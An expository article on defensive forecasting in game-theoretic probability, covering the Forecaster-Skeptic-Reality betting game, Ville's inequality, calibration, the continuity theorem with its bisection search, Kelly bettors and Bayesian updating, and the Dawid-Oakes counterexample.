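# Defensive forecasting: how a forecaster can defeat a chosen class of betting strategies

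## What does it mean to test forecasts by betting?

Defensive forecasting is a method for announcing probabilities, one event at a time, so that a bettor cannot profit from them however the events turn out, provided the forecaster knows the bettor's strategy beforehand. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced it in 2005. It belongs to game-theoretic probability, a branch of mathematics that builds probability theory on betting games instead of the standard foundation, measure theory (the general theory of the sizes of sets).

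Defensive forecasting presupposes a way to tell good probability forecasts from bad ones. A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance has made no obvious mistake whether or not it rains. Only a long run of forecasts and outcomes can count against him, and someone has to decide which features of that run matter. In game-theoretic probability, a second person does this by betting at the forecaster's odds. The forecasts are bad if this person starts with a small sum and becomes rich without ever borrowing.

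### The binary forecasting game

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2018), in *Defensive Forecasting*, the extended text of their 2005 conference paper, set out the game for yes-or-no events. It has three players. Round $n$ goes like this:

1. Reality may announce some background information, such as today's air pressure.
2. Forecaster announces a number $p_n$ between 0 and 1, his probability that the event will happen.
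3. Skeptic announces a stake $s_n$, which may be any real number, positive or negative.
4. Reality announces the outcome $y_n$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Skeptic begins with a capital of $K_0 = 1$, and after each round his capital becomes

$$K_n = K_{n-1} + s_n(y_n - p_n).$$

We can think of Skeptic as betting with tickets that each pay 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Forecaster's probability is the price of a ticket, and the stake is the number of tickets Skeptic buys. A negative stake means that he sells. At a price of 0.3, a stake of 2 costs him 0.6. If the event happens, he collects 2 and gains 1.4 overall. If it does not, he loses 0.6.

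He may choose any stakes, as long as his capital can never fall below zero, however the others play. He therefore risks only the 1 he started with and whatever he has won since. A betting strategy that obeys this rule is a *test* of the forecasts.

Every player sees all earlier moves, and Reality moves last. The game assumes nothing about where outcomes come from. In *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers*, a chapter of their first book on the subject, Shafer and Vovk (2001) allow Reality to be just the list of things that happened, with no strategy behind it. They also allow her to watch the bets and choose outcomes out of malice.

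Suppose Forecaster announces 0.5 on each of 100 rounds, and 70 of the outcomes are ones. Skeptic suspects that ones are more common than Forecaster thinks, so on every round he sets his stake to half his current capital. Since a ticket costs 0.5, he spends a quarter of his capital. A one multiplies his capital by 1.25 and a zero multiplies it by 0.75. The order of the outcomes makes no difference, and he finishes with

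$$1.25^{70} \times 0.75^{30} \approx 1{,}085.$$

He would have finished with about 6.6 if there had been 60 ones, and with 0.04 if there had been 50. He needs at least 57 ones to come out ahead. The best fixed proportion for this sequence was to buy a number of tickets equal to 0.8 times his capital, which would have left him with about 3,745, but he had to choose his stakes before he saw the outcomes.

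### Why capital counts as evidence

Suppose the forecasts are right, meaning that the outcomes come from a probability distribution $P$ and each $p_n$ is the probability of a one under $P$, given everything that has happened so far. Then every bet has zero expected profit, because Skeptic gains $s_n(1-p_n)$ with probability $p_n$ and loses $s_n p_n$ with probability $1-p_n$. His expected capital therefore stays at 1, even if he stops betting the first time his capital reaches some level $C$. Since his capital is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches $C$ is at most $1/C$; a higher probability would make the expected value greater than 1. This is Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues recount in *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) that he called it the theorem of gamblers'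 ruin, because a gambler who starts with one unit has little chance of winning the casino's entire fortune.

In the example, the inequality means that if the true probability had been 0.5 on every round, Skeptic's chance of ever getting that rich would have been at most about 1 in 1,085.

Skeptic may look at his capital after every round and stop when he pleases, because the inequality covers the highest point his capital reaches over the whole game. An ordinary significance test is not valid if the experimenter keeps checking the data and stops when the result looks good. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to doing something similar. Statisticians now also use the inequality outside the theory of forecasting. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026), for example, applies it to models of neural recordings, with one model betting against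 another.

*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) suggests that multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention, and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might count as conclusive. The same paper treats the 5% significance test as a crude bet of this sort, in which the tester pays 1 for a ticket that returns 20 if the data fall in a region he picked beforehand, and nothing otherwise. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, 70 or more ones turn up about once in 25,000 tries, so a ticket on that event would have paid some 25,000, far more than Skeptic's 1,085. But Skeptic would have had to choose 70 in advance, and with 69 ones he would have lost his whole stake.

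Skeptic's capital can also be read as a likelihood ratio. His rule of staking half his capital is equivalent to betting on the hypothesis that each outcome is a one with probability 0.625. The observed sequence is 1,085 times as probable under that hypothesis as under Forecaster's probability of 0.5.

One might still worry that bets are a special kind of test, and that some failures of the forecasts would escape every bettor. Ville proved that this does not happen. Take any event $A$ whose probability under $P$ is less than $\varepsilon$. There is a strategy for Skeptic, with no risk of bankruptcy, that takes his capital above $1/\varepsilon$ whenever $A$ happens. If $A$ has probability zero, there is one that makes him infinitely rich. For an event that a fixed number of rounds will settle, the strategy is easy to write down. After each round Skeptic should hold

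$$\frac{P(A \text{ given the outcomes so far})}{P(A)}.$$

This amount starts at 1, never goes negative, and ends at $1/P(A)$ if $A$ has happened. Skeptic's stake on each round is the difference between the capital he must hold after a one and after a zero. If $A$ is the event that the first three outcomes are all ones, and the forecasts are 0.5, his capital goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 if $A$ happens, and falls to 0 if any of the three outcomes is a zero. Events that depend on an infinite sequence require a limiting argument, but the idea is the same. So if a statistician could reject $P$ because an improbable event named in advance happened, Skeptic can produce the same evidence by betting on that event and multiplying his capital.

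Ville's theorem establishes that a betting strategy exists, but the strategy may not be computable. Shafer (2007), in *Game-Theoretic Probability and Defensive Forecasting*, points out that finding one is a separate task, which he and Vovk did by hand for classical results such as the law of large numbers. The theorem also assumes that the forecasts come from a full distribution $P$, whereas a real forecaster may have only the numbers he has announced. A later working paper, *Prequential probability: game-theoretic = measure theoretic*, largely removes this second limitation for yes-or-no outcomes by proving that the betting and measure-theoretic definitions of probability agree on all the events that matter in practice.

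To infer from Skeptic's becoming rich that the forecasts were bad, we need an assumption beyond the mathematics, namely that nobody multiplies his capital by a large factor against good forecasts without risking bankruptcy. Shafer presents this as a betting version of Cournot's principle, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held in 1843 that probability theory connects to the physical world only by ruling out events of vanishingly small probability. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) goes further and treats the prediction that such bettors will fail as the meaning of a probability. Either way, Skeptic may have been lucky, though a capital of 1,085 makes luck a poor explanation.

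### From von Mises to Shafer and Vovk

The idea of defining chance by the failure of gamblers goes back to Richard von Mises, an applied mathematician who in 1919 tried to found probability on infinite random sequences, which he called collectives. *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009) gives his two axioms: the frequency of ones must converge to a limit, and it must converge to the same limit in any subsequence that a rule picks out by looking only at earlier terms. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … fails the second axiom, because a rule can pick out every other term and get only ones. Von Mises's gambler may therefore choose when to bet, but Ville showed in his 1939 thesis that this leaves him too weak. For any countable list of selection rules, as *Randomness* (2015) states the result, some sequence passes them all with a limit of 1/2 although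 its running frequency of ones never falls below 1/2. A gambler who bets the same small sum on "one" every time cannot go broke against such a sequence, and he gets richer as the lead of the ones grows. Ville therefore let his gambler vary both the size and the side of the bet, and called the resulting capital a *martingale*. Probabilists adopted the martingale but mostly dropped the betting interpretation. In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid introduced an approach to forecasting that he called prequential, for "predictive" and "sequential". Its central principle, as Dawid and Vovk state it in *Prequential probability* (1999), is that a forecaster should be judged only on the forecasts he issued and the outcomes that followed, not on what he would have forecast had the outcomes been different. Skeptic's capital satisfies this principle. Shafer and Vovk then rebuilt large parts of probability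 theory on the betting game in two books, *Probability and Finance: It's Only a Game!* (2001) and *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance* (2019).

### Calibration

Calibration is the property people most often ask of forecasts. Forecasts of rain are calibrated if it rained on about 30% of the days when the forecaster said 30%, on about 80% of the days when he said 80%, and so on for every value he used often enough to judge.

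The requirement is stricter than asking that the forecasts be right on average. Suppose a forecaster says 30% on 100 days and 70% on another 100, and it rains on 50 days of each group. His average forecast of 50% matches the overall frequency of rain, but it rains more often than he says in the first group and less often in the second. Skeptic can profit from this by betting only on the 30% days, each time setting his stake to half his current capital. Rain multiplies his capital by 1.35 and a dry day by 0.85, so after the 100 days he has about 972 times his starting capital.

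Calibration alone does not make forecasts good. If wet and dry days strictly alternate, a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated but misses the pattern. Vovk and colleagues make the same point about a forecaster who ignores the background information that Reality supplies. A bettor can profit from this kind of failure too. If Skeptic buys before each wet day and sells before each dry one, always with a stake of half his capital, he multiplies his money by 1.25 every day, and by nearly five billion over 100 days.

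Skeptic does not have to decide in advance which of these faults to look for, because he can divide his initial capital into accounts and run a different strategy in each. In the first example, he could have put half his money in an account that bet on ones and half in an account that bet on zeros. Whether there were 70 ones or 70 zeros, he would have finished with at least 542, half of what he would have had by putting everything in the right account. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) gives the general result that a weighted sum of strategies wins against a sequence exactly when at least one of its members does. Even an infinite list of tests can therefore be combined into a single strategy for the forecaster to play against.

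### Two ways to lose money

Philosophers who judge beliefs by bets usually have in mind a different kind of loss, the kind caused by a *Dutch book*, which is a set of bets that loses money in every possible case. Suppose someone prices a ticket on rain at 0.6 and a ticket on no rain at 0.5. A bettor can sell him both tickets for 1.1, pay out 1 on the winning ticket, and keep 0.1 whether or not it rains. To avoid Dutch books, a person's prices must obey the rules of probability. Philosophers call such prices coherent.

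Shafer, in *The Game-Theoretic Framework for Probability* (2006), traces this idea of fairness to Blaise Pascal, who used it to divide the stakes of an unfinished game. Peter and Paul are playing for 100 dollars. Peter needs one more point and Paul needs two. If Paul wins the next point, they are level and his share is worth 50 dollars. If he loses it, he gets nothing, so his fair share now is 25 dollars. At any other price, one of them could be sure of a profit. Shafer presents Ville's idea as a second kind of fairness, in which nobody gets rich without risking bankruptcy.

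In the binary game, Forecaster satisfies the first kind of fairness whenever $p_n$ lies between 0 and 1, because at least one of the two outcomes then leaves Skeptic no better off, whatever he stakes. Even foolish forecasts are therefore safe from a Dutch book. The forecaster who said 0.5 a hundred times was coherent, since his numbers are the probabilities of a fair coin, but he still lost 1,084 to Skeptic. He would have won on many other sequences.

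In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid put the difficulty to Bayesian statisticians, who take coherence as their standard. He imagined a forecaster who estimates a very large number of unrelated quantities and gives a median for each, a value that he thinks the true one is equally likely to be above or below. The forecaster then learns that 80% of the true values lie above his medians, which his own probabilities made almost impossible. Dawid also proved, as Oakes (1985) summarises the result, that a coherent forecaster must be certain in advance that his forecasts will turn out calibrated, although the outcomes may show that they are not.

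Defensive forecasting aims to prevent this second kind of loss, along the sequence that actually occurs. A strategy *exploits* a forecaster if its capital grows without bound against him while it risks only a bounded amount. No forecaster can be safe from every strategy. If the forecasts are always 0.5, a bettor who guesses each outcome correctly can double his money on every round, and some strategy makes those guesses. A forecaster is therefore called *unexploitable relative to a stated class* of strategies if no strategy in the class exploits him, even when Reality chooses the outcomes to make him lose.

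## How does a forecaster defeat a known betting strategy?

The smallest class of strategies has one member. If Forecaster knows that strategy, and its stakes change continuously with his forecast, he can keep Skeptic's capital from ever rising, however the events turn out. Vovk and colleagues proved this in 2005 for yes-or-no events. Their proof takes a few lines, and the most advanced fact it uses is that a continuous curve cannot pass from one side of zero to the other without touching it.

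### The theorem

In the binary game, Skeptic names his stake after he hears the forecast $p$. He already knows the past and the background information when the round begins, so if he follows a fixed strategy, his stake can vary only with $p$. His strategy for round $n$ is therefore a function $S_n(p)$ that gives his stake at each possible forecast.

The theorem concerns a game with a different order of moves. Skeptic first announces the whole function $S_n$, which must be continuous on the interval from 0 to 1. Only then does Forecaster announce $p_n$, and Reality chooses the outcome last, as before. Skeptic's stake is now $S_n(p_n)$, so his capital becomes

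$$K_n = K_{n-1} + S_n(p_n)(y_n - p_n).$$

The theorem is that Forecaster has a strategy in this game that guarantees $K_0 \ge K_1 \ge K_2 \ge \cdots$, whatever Skeptic and Reality do.

To prove it, we only need to show how Forecaster gets through a single round.

- If $S_n(p) = 0$ for some $p$, he announces that $p$. Skeptic then makes no bet, and his capital stays where it was.
- If $S_n$ is positive everywhere, he announces 1. Skeptic pays 1 for each ticket, and no ticket ever returns more than 1, so he breaks even if the event happens and loses if it does not.
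- If $S_n$ is negative everywhere, he announces 0. Skeptic gives tickets away for nothing. He breaks even if the event does not happen and loses if it does.

A continuous function on an interval is positive everywhere, negative everywhere, or zero somewhere. These are the only cases because, by the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that is positive at one point and negative at another is zero somewhere between them.

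### Who has to know what

Forecaster succeeds because the new order of moves lets him see Skeptic's move $S_n$ before he announces his forecast $p_n$. Vovk's Tokyo lecture *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction* (2006) identifies this as the step that makes the method possible, noting that the betting game does not require Forecaster to ignore Skeptic. Forecaster must also be able to calculate the value of $S_n$ at any forecast he is considering.

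Forecaster does not need to know what Skeptic will do in later rounds. Skeptic can choose a new function each round, based on everything that has happened so far, and can plan it with Reality. He can even bet money he does not have, because the proof does not use the rule against bankruptcy.

Reality sees the forecast before she chooses the outcome. Foster and Hart (2022) call this property leakiness in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*. A forecaster who picks his number at random must keep it secret until the outcome is fixed, since an opponent who saw it could exploit it. The defensive forecaster does not randomise, so he does not need to keep his forecast secret.

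Skeptic, however, must bet as he announced. Suppose his function is zero at 0.6, Forecaster announces 0.6, and Skeptic buys a ticket anyway. If Reality cooperates with him, she chooses 1 and he gains 0.4, and they can repeat this every round. The theorem protects Forecaster only against a strategy he knows, not against a bettor who can choose his bet after seeing the forecast.

The defensive forecaster prevents Skeptic from making any gain, without learning anything about how the outcomes come about. Even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities could not guarantee this, because Ville's inequality only makes it improbable that Skeptic will get rich against him. Foster and Hart suggest calling methods of this kind "backcasting" rather than forecasting, since the forecaster chooses each new forecast to offset past errors.

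A weak test also produces weak forecasts. If Skeptic always stakes half his capital on "one", his stake is positive whatever the forecast, so Forecaster announces 1 on every round. Skeptic then never gains, and he loses half his capital on each zero. The forecasts are useless, however, because this Skeptic tests only for an excess of ones. If he opens a second account that bets on zeros in the same way, Forecaster can defeat the pair by repeating the previous outcome as his forecast. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) reaches the same rule by requiring only that the average forecast match the overall frequency of ones. After $T$ rounds the two differ by at most $1/T$, although every forecast is either 0 or 1. To produce more informative forecasts, Forecaster needs an opponent whose stake depends on the forecast.

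### Finding the forecast

The proof asks whether $S_n$ is zero anywhere, which sounds as though Forecaster must examine the whole function. In practice he can start with the two ends. Perdomo and Recht call their procedure *anticorrelation search*:

1. If $S_n(1) \ge 0$, announce 1.
2. Otherwise, if $S_n(0) \le 0$, announce 0.
3. Otherwise, $S_n$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Look for a root between them by bisection.

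Under this procedure, the forecaster sometimes announces 1 even when the function has a root inside the interval. Announcing 1 is as safe as announcing the root, because a Skeptic who buys tickets at a price of 1 cannot profit.

Bisection evaluates the function at the midpoint of the interval. A root lies in the right half if the value is positive and in the left half if it is negative. Forecaster keeps the half with the root and repeats. Ten repetitions narrow the interval to less than a thousandth of its original width. In their 2005 experiments, Vovk and colleagues used ten repetitions and skipped the endpoint checks. The checks were unnecessary because if the function is positive everywhere, the search always keeps the right half and so moves towards 1 anyway, and if the function is negative everywhere, the search moves towards 0.

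The search will rarely find an exact root. If the stake at the announced forecast is $\varepsilon$ instead of zero, Skeptic can gain at most $\varepsilon$ on that round. Forecaster can tolerate this if he makes the search more precise as the game goes on. For example, he can keep the stake below $1/2$ on round 1, $1/4$ on round 2, $1/8$ on round 3, and so on. Skeptic then gains at most 1 over the whole infinite game, so his capital, which started at 1, never exceeds 2, and Forecaster still defeats the test.

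### Two bettors and Bayes' rule

The method becomes more interesting when Skeptic divides his money between bettors who disagree. Suppose that each of them stakes by the Kelly rule, named after the engineer John Kelly. It is meant for a bettor who wants his capital to grow as fast as possible in the long run. If his capital is $K$, he believes the probability is $q$, and the price is $p$, he buys

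$$\frac{K(q-p)}{p(1-p)}$$

tickets. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that this stake maximises the expected logarithm of his capital. A little algebra gives his capital after the round: $Kq/p$ if the event happens, and $K(1-q)/(1-p)$ if it does not.

Let one bettor have a capital of 2 and believe 0.7, and let the other have a capital of 1 and believe 0.4. (Skeptic starts with 3 here instead of 1, to keep the numbers simple. The theorem holds for any starting capital.) Together they stake

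$$S(p) = \frac{2(0.7-p) + 1(0.4-p)}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1.8-3p}{p(1-p)}.$$

This is zero at $p = 0.6$. Bisection would also locate the root. The function is 1.2 at 0.5, −2.4 at 0.75, −0.32 at 0.625 and 0.46 at 0.5625, so after four evaluations the root must lie between 0.5625 and 0.625. When Forecaster announces 0.6, the first bettor wants to buy 0.83 tickets and the second wants to sell 0.83. The two bets cancel, so Skeptic as a whole has nothing at stake.

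| | At the start | After a one | After a zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the bettor who believes 0.7 | 2 | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| Capital of the bettor who believes 0.4 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Forecast for the next round | 0.6 | 0.633 | 0.55 |

With Kelly bettors, the root is always the average of their beliefs, weighted by their capital. When the outcome is one, the bettor who gave it the higher probability gains money, so the next forecast moves towards his belief.

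A Bayesian statistician would have arrived at the same numbers. Let her treat the two beliefs as rival hypotheses and give them prior probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, the bettors' shares of the money. Her probability of a one is then $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.7 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.4 = 0.6$. When a one occurs, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first hypothesis to

$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.7}{0.6} = \frac{7}{9} \approx 0.778,$$

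which is the first bettor's new share, 2.33 out of 3. Her next forecast is 0.633. So Forecaster, who is only trying to stop Skeptic from making money, ends up updating by Bayes' rule.

Beygelzimer and colleagues proved this equivalence for a prediction market, in which nobody plays Forecaster and the price settles at the root of $S$, where buying and selling orders balance. They also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with equal capital and randomly chosen beliefs. After 15 rounds, 10 of which had outcome 1, the distribution of capital over the beliefs almost exactly matched the probabilities of a Bayesian who had started by considering every value equally likely.

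The fixed total also limits what each bettor can win. Neither can hold more than 3, because the other's capital never falls below zero, so the first bettor can multiply his money by at most 1.5 and the second by at most 3. In general, a bettor who starts with a share $w$ of the total can multiply his money by at most $1/w$. Beygelzimer and colleagues state the same limit in terms of logarithmic loss, the sum over all rounds of $-\ln$ of the probability given to what happened. The market's loss exceeds a bettor's loss by at most $\ln(1/w)$, which is 0.41 for the first bettor and 1.10 for the second. A single forecaster can therefore defend against many known strategies at once, although the bound is loose for a strategy with a small share.

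The forecast follows Bayes' rule here because both bettors stake the full Kelly amount, which the theorem does not require. If the first bettor buys only half the Kelly amount, the root moves to 0.55. Skeptic's total still cannot grow, but the forecast is no longer the Bayesian average for the original shares. In a simulation where every bettor staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the price stayed volatile and tracked a frequency that weighted recent outcomes more heavily than old ones.

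The Kelly rule does not quite satisfy the theorem's conditions, because the stake has $p(1-p)$ in its denominator and grows without bound as the forecast approaches 0 or 1. At a price of 0.01 the first bettor would want about 139 tickets, and at 0.001 about 1,399. He could afford either purchase, which would cost roughly 1.4. But $S$ is undefined at 0 and 1, so Forecaster cannot carry out the endpoint checks. He does not need them as long as both beliefs lie strictly between 0 and 1, because the combined stake is then positive near 0 and negative near 1, so it must have a root in between.

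### More than two outcomes

Suppose tomorrow may be dry, rainy or snowy. A forecast now consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. We can draw it as a point in a triangle whose corners are the three outcomes. Skeptic can bet on each outcome separately, so his stake at a given forecast is an arrow (a vector) instead of a single number.

In a triangle, the intermediate value theorem no longer helps, so Forecaster needs a stronger result about continuous functions. An arrow on an interval can point only left or right and must shrink to zero length before it reverses, but an arrow in a triangle can turn to the opposite direction while keeping its full length.

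Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, in *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, use a fixed-point theorem. In their game the outcomes $y$ form a bounded set of points in space, and Forecaster announces a point $f$. If Skeptic's stake is the vector $S(f)$, he gains the inner product

$$S(f) \cdot (y - f),$$

which is positive when the arrow and the step from $f$ to $y$ point in broadly the same direction. The binary game and the weather triangle both fit this pattern. So does a game in which Forecaster predicts a temperature within known limits, and another in which he also predicts the squared error of his own prediction.

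Forecaster must choose $f$ from the convex hull of the outcomes, the smallest closed convex set that contains them all. For the weather, this is the triangle. If he strayed outside, Skeptic would have a bet that gains on every outcome, which is a Dutch book. Inside the hull, he looks for a point at which $S(f)\cdot(y-f) \le 0$ for every outcome $y$. The existence proof has three steps:

1. From each point $f$, move along the arrow to $f + S(f)$. If that leads out of the hull, return to the nearest point of the hull.
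2. The resulting map is continuous and takes the hull into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some point $f$ ends up where it started.
3. For this $f$, either the arrow is zero or $f$ lies on the boundary and the arrow points straight out. If it had any component towards an outcome $y$, a small step from $f$ towards $y$ would bring us closer to $f + S(f)$, and $f$ would not be the nearest point.

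In the binary game, an arrow that points straight out of the interval corresponds to a forecast of 0 or 1 when the function never changes sign. Vovk and colleagues also allow infinitely many dimensions, using the Schauder–Tikhonov theorem in place of Brouwer's.

Foster and Hart give a shorter proof for finitely many dimensions and show that the result and Brouwer's theorem can each be derived from the other. A general proof therefore needs something at least as strong as Brouwer's theorem. That theorem only establishes that a suitable forecast exists, and Vovk and colleagues left open how to compute it. The forecast is still easy to compute against some strategies, such as those of Kelly bettors. Forecaster can announce the capital-weighted average of their beliefs about each outcome, and their total capital will not change.

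### Takemura's lemma

Akimichi Takemura's version of the theorem applies when the forecast is a full probability distribution $P$ over the possible outcomes. The set of outcomes can be any compact metric space, such as a finite set or a closed interval of numbers. Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* proves it as follows. Skeptic announces a function $F(y, P)$, his gain if Forecaster says $P$ and the outcome is $y$. He must choose $F$ so that, for every $P$, his expected gain under $P$ is at most zero, which means he cannot expect a profit if the forecast is right.

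Now define

$$\varphi(Q, P) = \text{the expected value of } F(y, P) \text{ when } y \text{ is drawn from } Q.$$

This is Skeptic's average gain when Forecaster says $P$ but the outcomes really follow $Q$. When $Q$ equals $P$, it is at most zero. Ky Fan's minimax theorem then supplies a single forecast $P^*$ such that

$$\varphi(Q, P^*) \le \sup_P \varphi(P, P) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } Q.$$

We can take $Q$ to be the distribution that makes one outcome $y$ certain. The inequality then becomes $F(y, P^*) \le 0$. This holds for every $y$, so Forecaster announces $P^*$, and Skeptic cannot gain on any outcome.

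For yes-or-no events, $\varphi(q, p)$ is $S(p)(q-p)$, and the lemma gives a $p$ for which this is not positive for any $q$. This leads to the three cases of the original proof. If $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, $q$ can be on either side of it, so $S(p)$ must be zero. If $p$ is 1, $S(1)$ cannot be negative, and if $p$ is 0, $S(0)$ cannot be positive.

Ky Fan's minimax theorem allows $\varphi$ to depend on $P$ in a complicated way, as Skeptic's gain usually does, whereas von Neumann's better-known theorem would require $\varphi$ to be linear in both arguments. Ky Fan's theorem requires only *lower semicontinuity* in $P$, which is weaker than continuity. It means that if Skeptic gains more than some amount $c$ at a forecast, he also gains more than $c$ at every forecast close enough to it. His gain may therefore suddenly drop at a particular forecast, but not suddenly jump up there. Without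 this condition, Forecaster could find a series of safe forecasts that converge on one where Skeptic profits.

With yes-or-no events, the weaker condition gives little new freedom to a Skeptic whose bets have an expected gain of exactly zero. At any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, his gain after a one and his gain after a zero have opposite signs, so a sudden drop in either gain would mean a sudden jump in the other. The weaker condition gives him more freedom if he is willing to make bets with a negative expected gain. It also allows tests of randomness that are limits of increasing sequences of continuous functions.

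### Who discovered it

Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, first saw that continuity lets a forecaster pass a test in advance. He proved that for every lower semicontinuous test of randomness there is a probability distribution that the test cannot reject, whatever the outcome. When the test is the most demanding one of its kind, such a distribution is called a neutral measure. Vovk cites Levin's 1976 paper for this result, while *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond* (2026) credits a 1973 paper. Levin's forecaster makes only one forecast, for an entire infinite sequence. Vovk derives Takemura's lemma, in which the forecaster makes a forecast on every round, as a simple corollary of Levin's result.

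Kakade and Foster (2004), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, came to the idea from game theory. They wanted players who respond rationally to a public forecast to end up near an equilibrium, where no player gains by changing his strategy alone. The forecast had to remain accurate even though everyone saw it before acting. They relaxed calibration by giving each round a weight that fades smoothly as the forecast moves away from, say, 30%, rather than counting only the rounds on which it was exactly 30%. A deterministic forecaster can meet this weaker requirement, and *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) describes one that solves a fixed-point problem on each round.

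Takemura found the betting version in 2004. The 2005 paper has three authors, but Vovk attributes the theorem to Takemura alone in his 2006 lecture. He also says there that Kakade and Foster rediscovered Levin's approach through continuity, and *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (2013) treats their work and that of Vovk's group as independent. Foster and Hart trace the fixed-point result for vector fields to a lemma that Philip Hartman and Guido Stampacchia published in 1966, in work unrelated to forecasting. Takemura connected this result to Skeptic's capital, so that a forecaster can turn any continuous betting strategy into a forecasting rule.

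## Why must the strategy be continuous?

Forecaster defends by finding a forecast at which Skeptic stakes nothing, or an end point where Skeptic's bet cannot make money. If the stake jumps from positive to negative without passing through zero, there may be no such forecast, and Skeptic and Reality can then together beat Forecaster on every round.

The theorem requires the stake to be continuous only as a function of the current forecast. Skeptic may react as abruptly as he likes to anything both players know when the round begins. For example, he may buy a hundred tickets if yesterday was wet and sell a hundred if it was dry. Forecaster knows which function he faces before he announces his forecast, so the jump between the two does not harm him.

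### The counterexample of Dawid and Oakes

Suppose Reality chooses 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Skeptic stakes +1 on every forecast below 0.5 and −1 on all the others. If Forecaster announces 0.3, the event happens and Skeptic gains 0.7. If he announces 0.8, it does not happen and Skeptic gains 0.8. Forecaster's best choice is 0.5, which still lets Skeptic gain 0.5. None of the three cases in the proof applies, because the stake is positive below 0.5, negative from 0.5 upward, and never zero.

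A Skeptic who always stakes 1 could go bankrupt if Reality stopped cooperating. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, give a version that obeys the rule against bankruptcy. If Skeptic's capital is $K$, he buys $K/(1-p)$ tickets when the forecast $p$ is below 0.5 and sells $K/p$ tickets otherwise. He can never lose more than he has, and with Reality's help he doubles his money every round, turning 1 into 1,024 in ten rounds. They trace the argument back at least to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 essay on Rudolf Carnap's theory of inductive logic.

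Oakes and Dawid used the same sequence in 1985 to show that no forecasting algorithm can be calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. If Forecaster says 40% on a hundred days, it rains on all of them, and if he says 60%, it rains on none. In his Tokyo lecture, Vovk adds that the sequence looks computable. Anyone with a copy of Forecaster's program can run it, see which side of 50% the next forecast falls on, and predict the outcome perfectly, while the program is wrong every time.

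The lecture lists two ways around the difficulty, which Vovk calls cheats. We can forbid jumps in Skeptic's strategy or let Forecaster choose his number at random.

### Replacing the jump with a ramp

Let Skeptic stake +1 on forecasts up to 0.499 and −1 on forecasts from 0.501 upwards, and join the two levels with a straight line. Between them his stake is

$$S(p) = \frac{0.5 - p}{0.001}.$$

This function is continuous and has a root at 0.5. Forecaster announces 0.5, Skeptic stakes nothing, and his gain is zero instead of 0.5.

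Reality still follows her rule, so every outcome is now a zero, and Forecaster goes on saying 0.5 forever. He has defeated this Skeptic with terrible forecasts. We can make Skeptic more demanding by having him also test for overall bias. Let $B$ be the number of ones so far minus the sum of the forecasts so far, and let Skeptic add $B$ to his stake. As long as $B$ lies between −1 and 1, the root is at

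$$p = 0.5 + 0.001\,B.$$

On the first round $B$ is zero, Forecaster announces 0.5, and the outcome is 0. This makes $B$ −0.5, so he next announces 0.4995, which is below Reality's threshold, so the outcome is 1. $B$ rises to 0.0005, and the third forecast is 0.5000005. The outcomes keep alternating between 0 and 1, and the forecasts settle at 0.50025 before each 0 and 0.49975 before each 1, while Skeptic's stake is zero on every round.

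Rounded to two decimal places, these forecasts are all 0.50, and half the outcomes are ones, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated. But the original Skeptic, who can tell 0.49975 from 0.50025, would still gain about 0.5 per round against them.

In the general case, which Vovk and colleagues describe in their 2005 paper, Skeptic combines many tests of calibration. Each test checks the forecasts in a small neighbourhood, with a weight that fades continuously towards the edge. If the neighbourhoods cover the whole interval and can be as narrow as we like, a defensive forecaster who faces Reality's rule must produce forecasts that converge to 0.5. The forecasts still fall on the wrong side of 0.5, but no continuous test can detect this.

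Forecaster needs a longer search when the ramp is steeper. With the ramp above, he must come within a millionth of the root to keep the stake below 0.001, which takes about 20 halvings of the interval. A ramp a thousand times narrower takes ten more. If the strategy jumps instead, no number of halvings is enough, because Skeptic stakes a full ticket at every forecast the search examines.

### Drawing the forecast at random

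Now give Skeptic his jump back and let Forecaster toss a fair coin between two forecasts that lie a distance $\delta$ apart, one on either side of 0.5. Reality knows that he is doing this, but she must choose the outcome without seeing which number he drew. With $\delta = 0.01$ the possible results are:

| Forecast drawn | Skeptic's stake | His gain if the outcome is 1 | His gain if the outcome is 0 |
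|---|---|---|---|
| 0.495 | +1 | 0.505 | −0.495 |
| 0.505 | −1 | −0.495 | 0.505 |
| Average | | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Skeptic's expected gain per round is $\delta/2$ whatever Reality does. With $\delta = 0.01$, he can expect to gain 0.5 over 100 rounds, compared with at least 50 against a forecaster who does not randomise.

If Reality does see the number first, she chooses 1 when it is 0.495 and 0 when it is 0.505, and Skeptic again gains more than 0.5 on every round.

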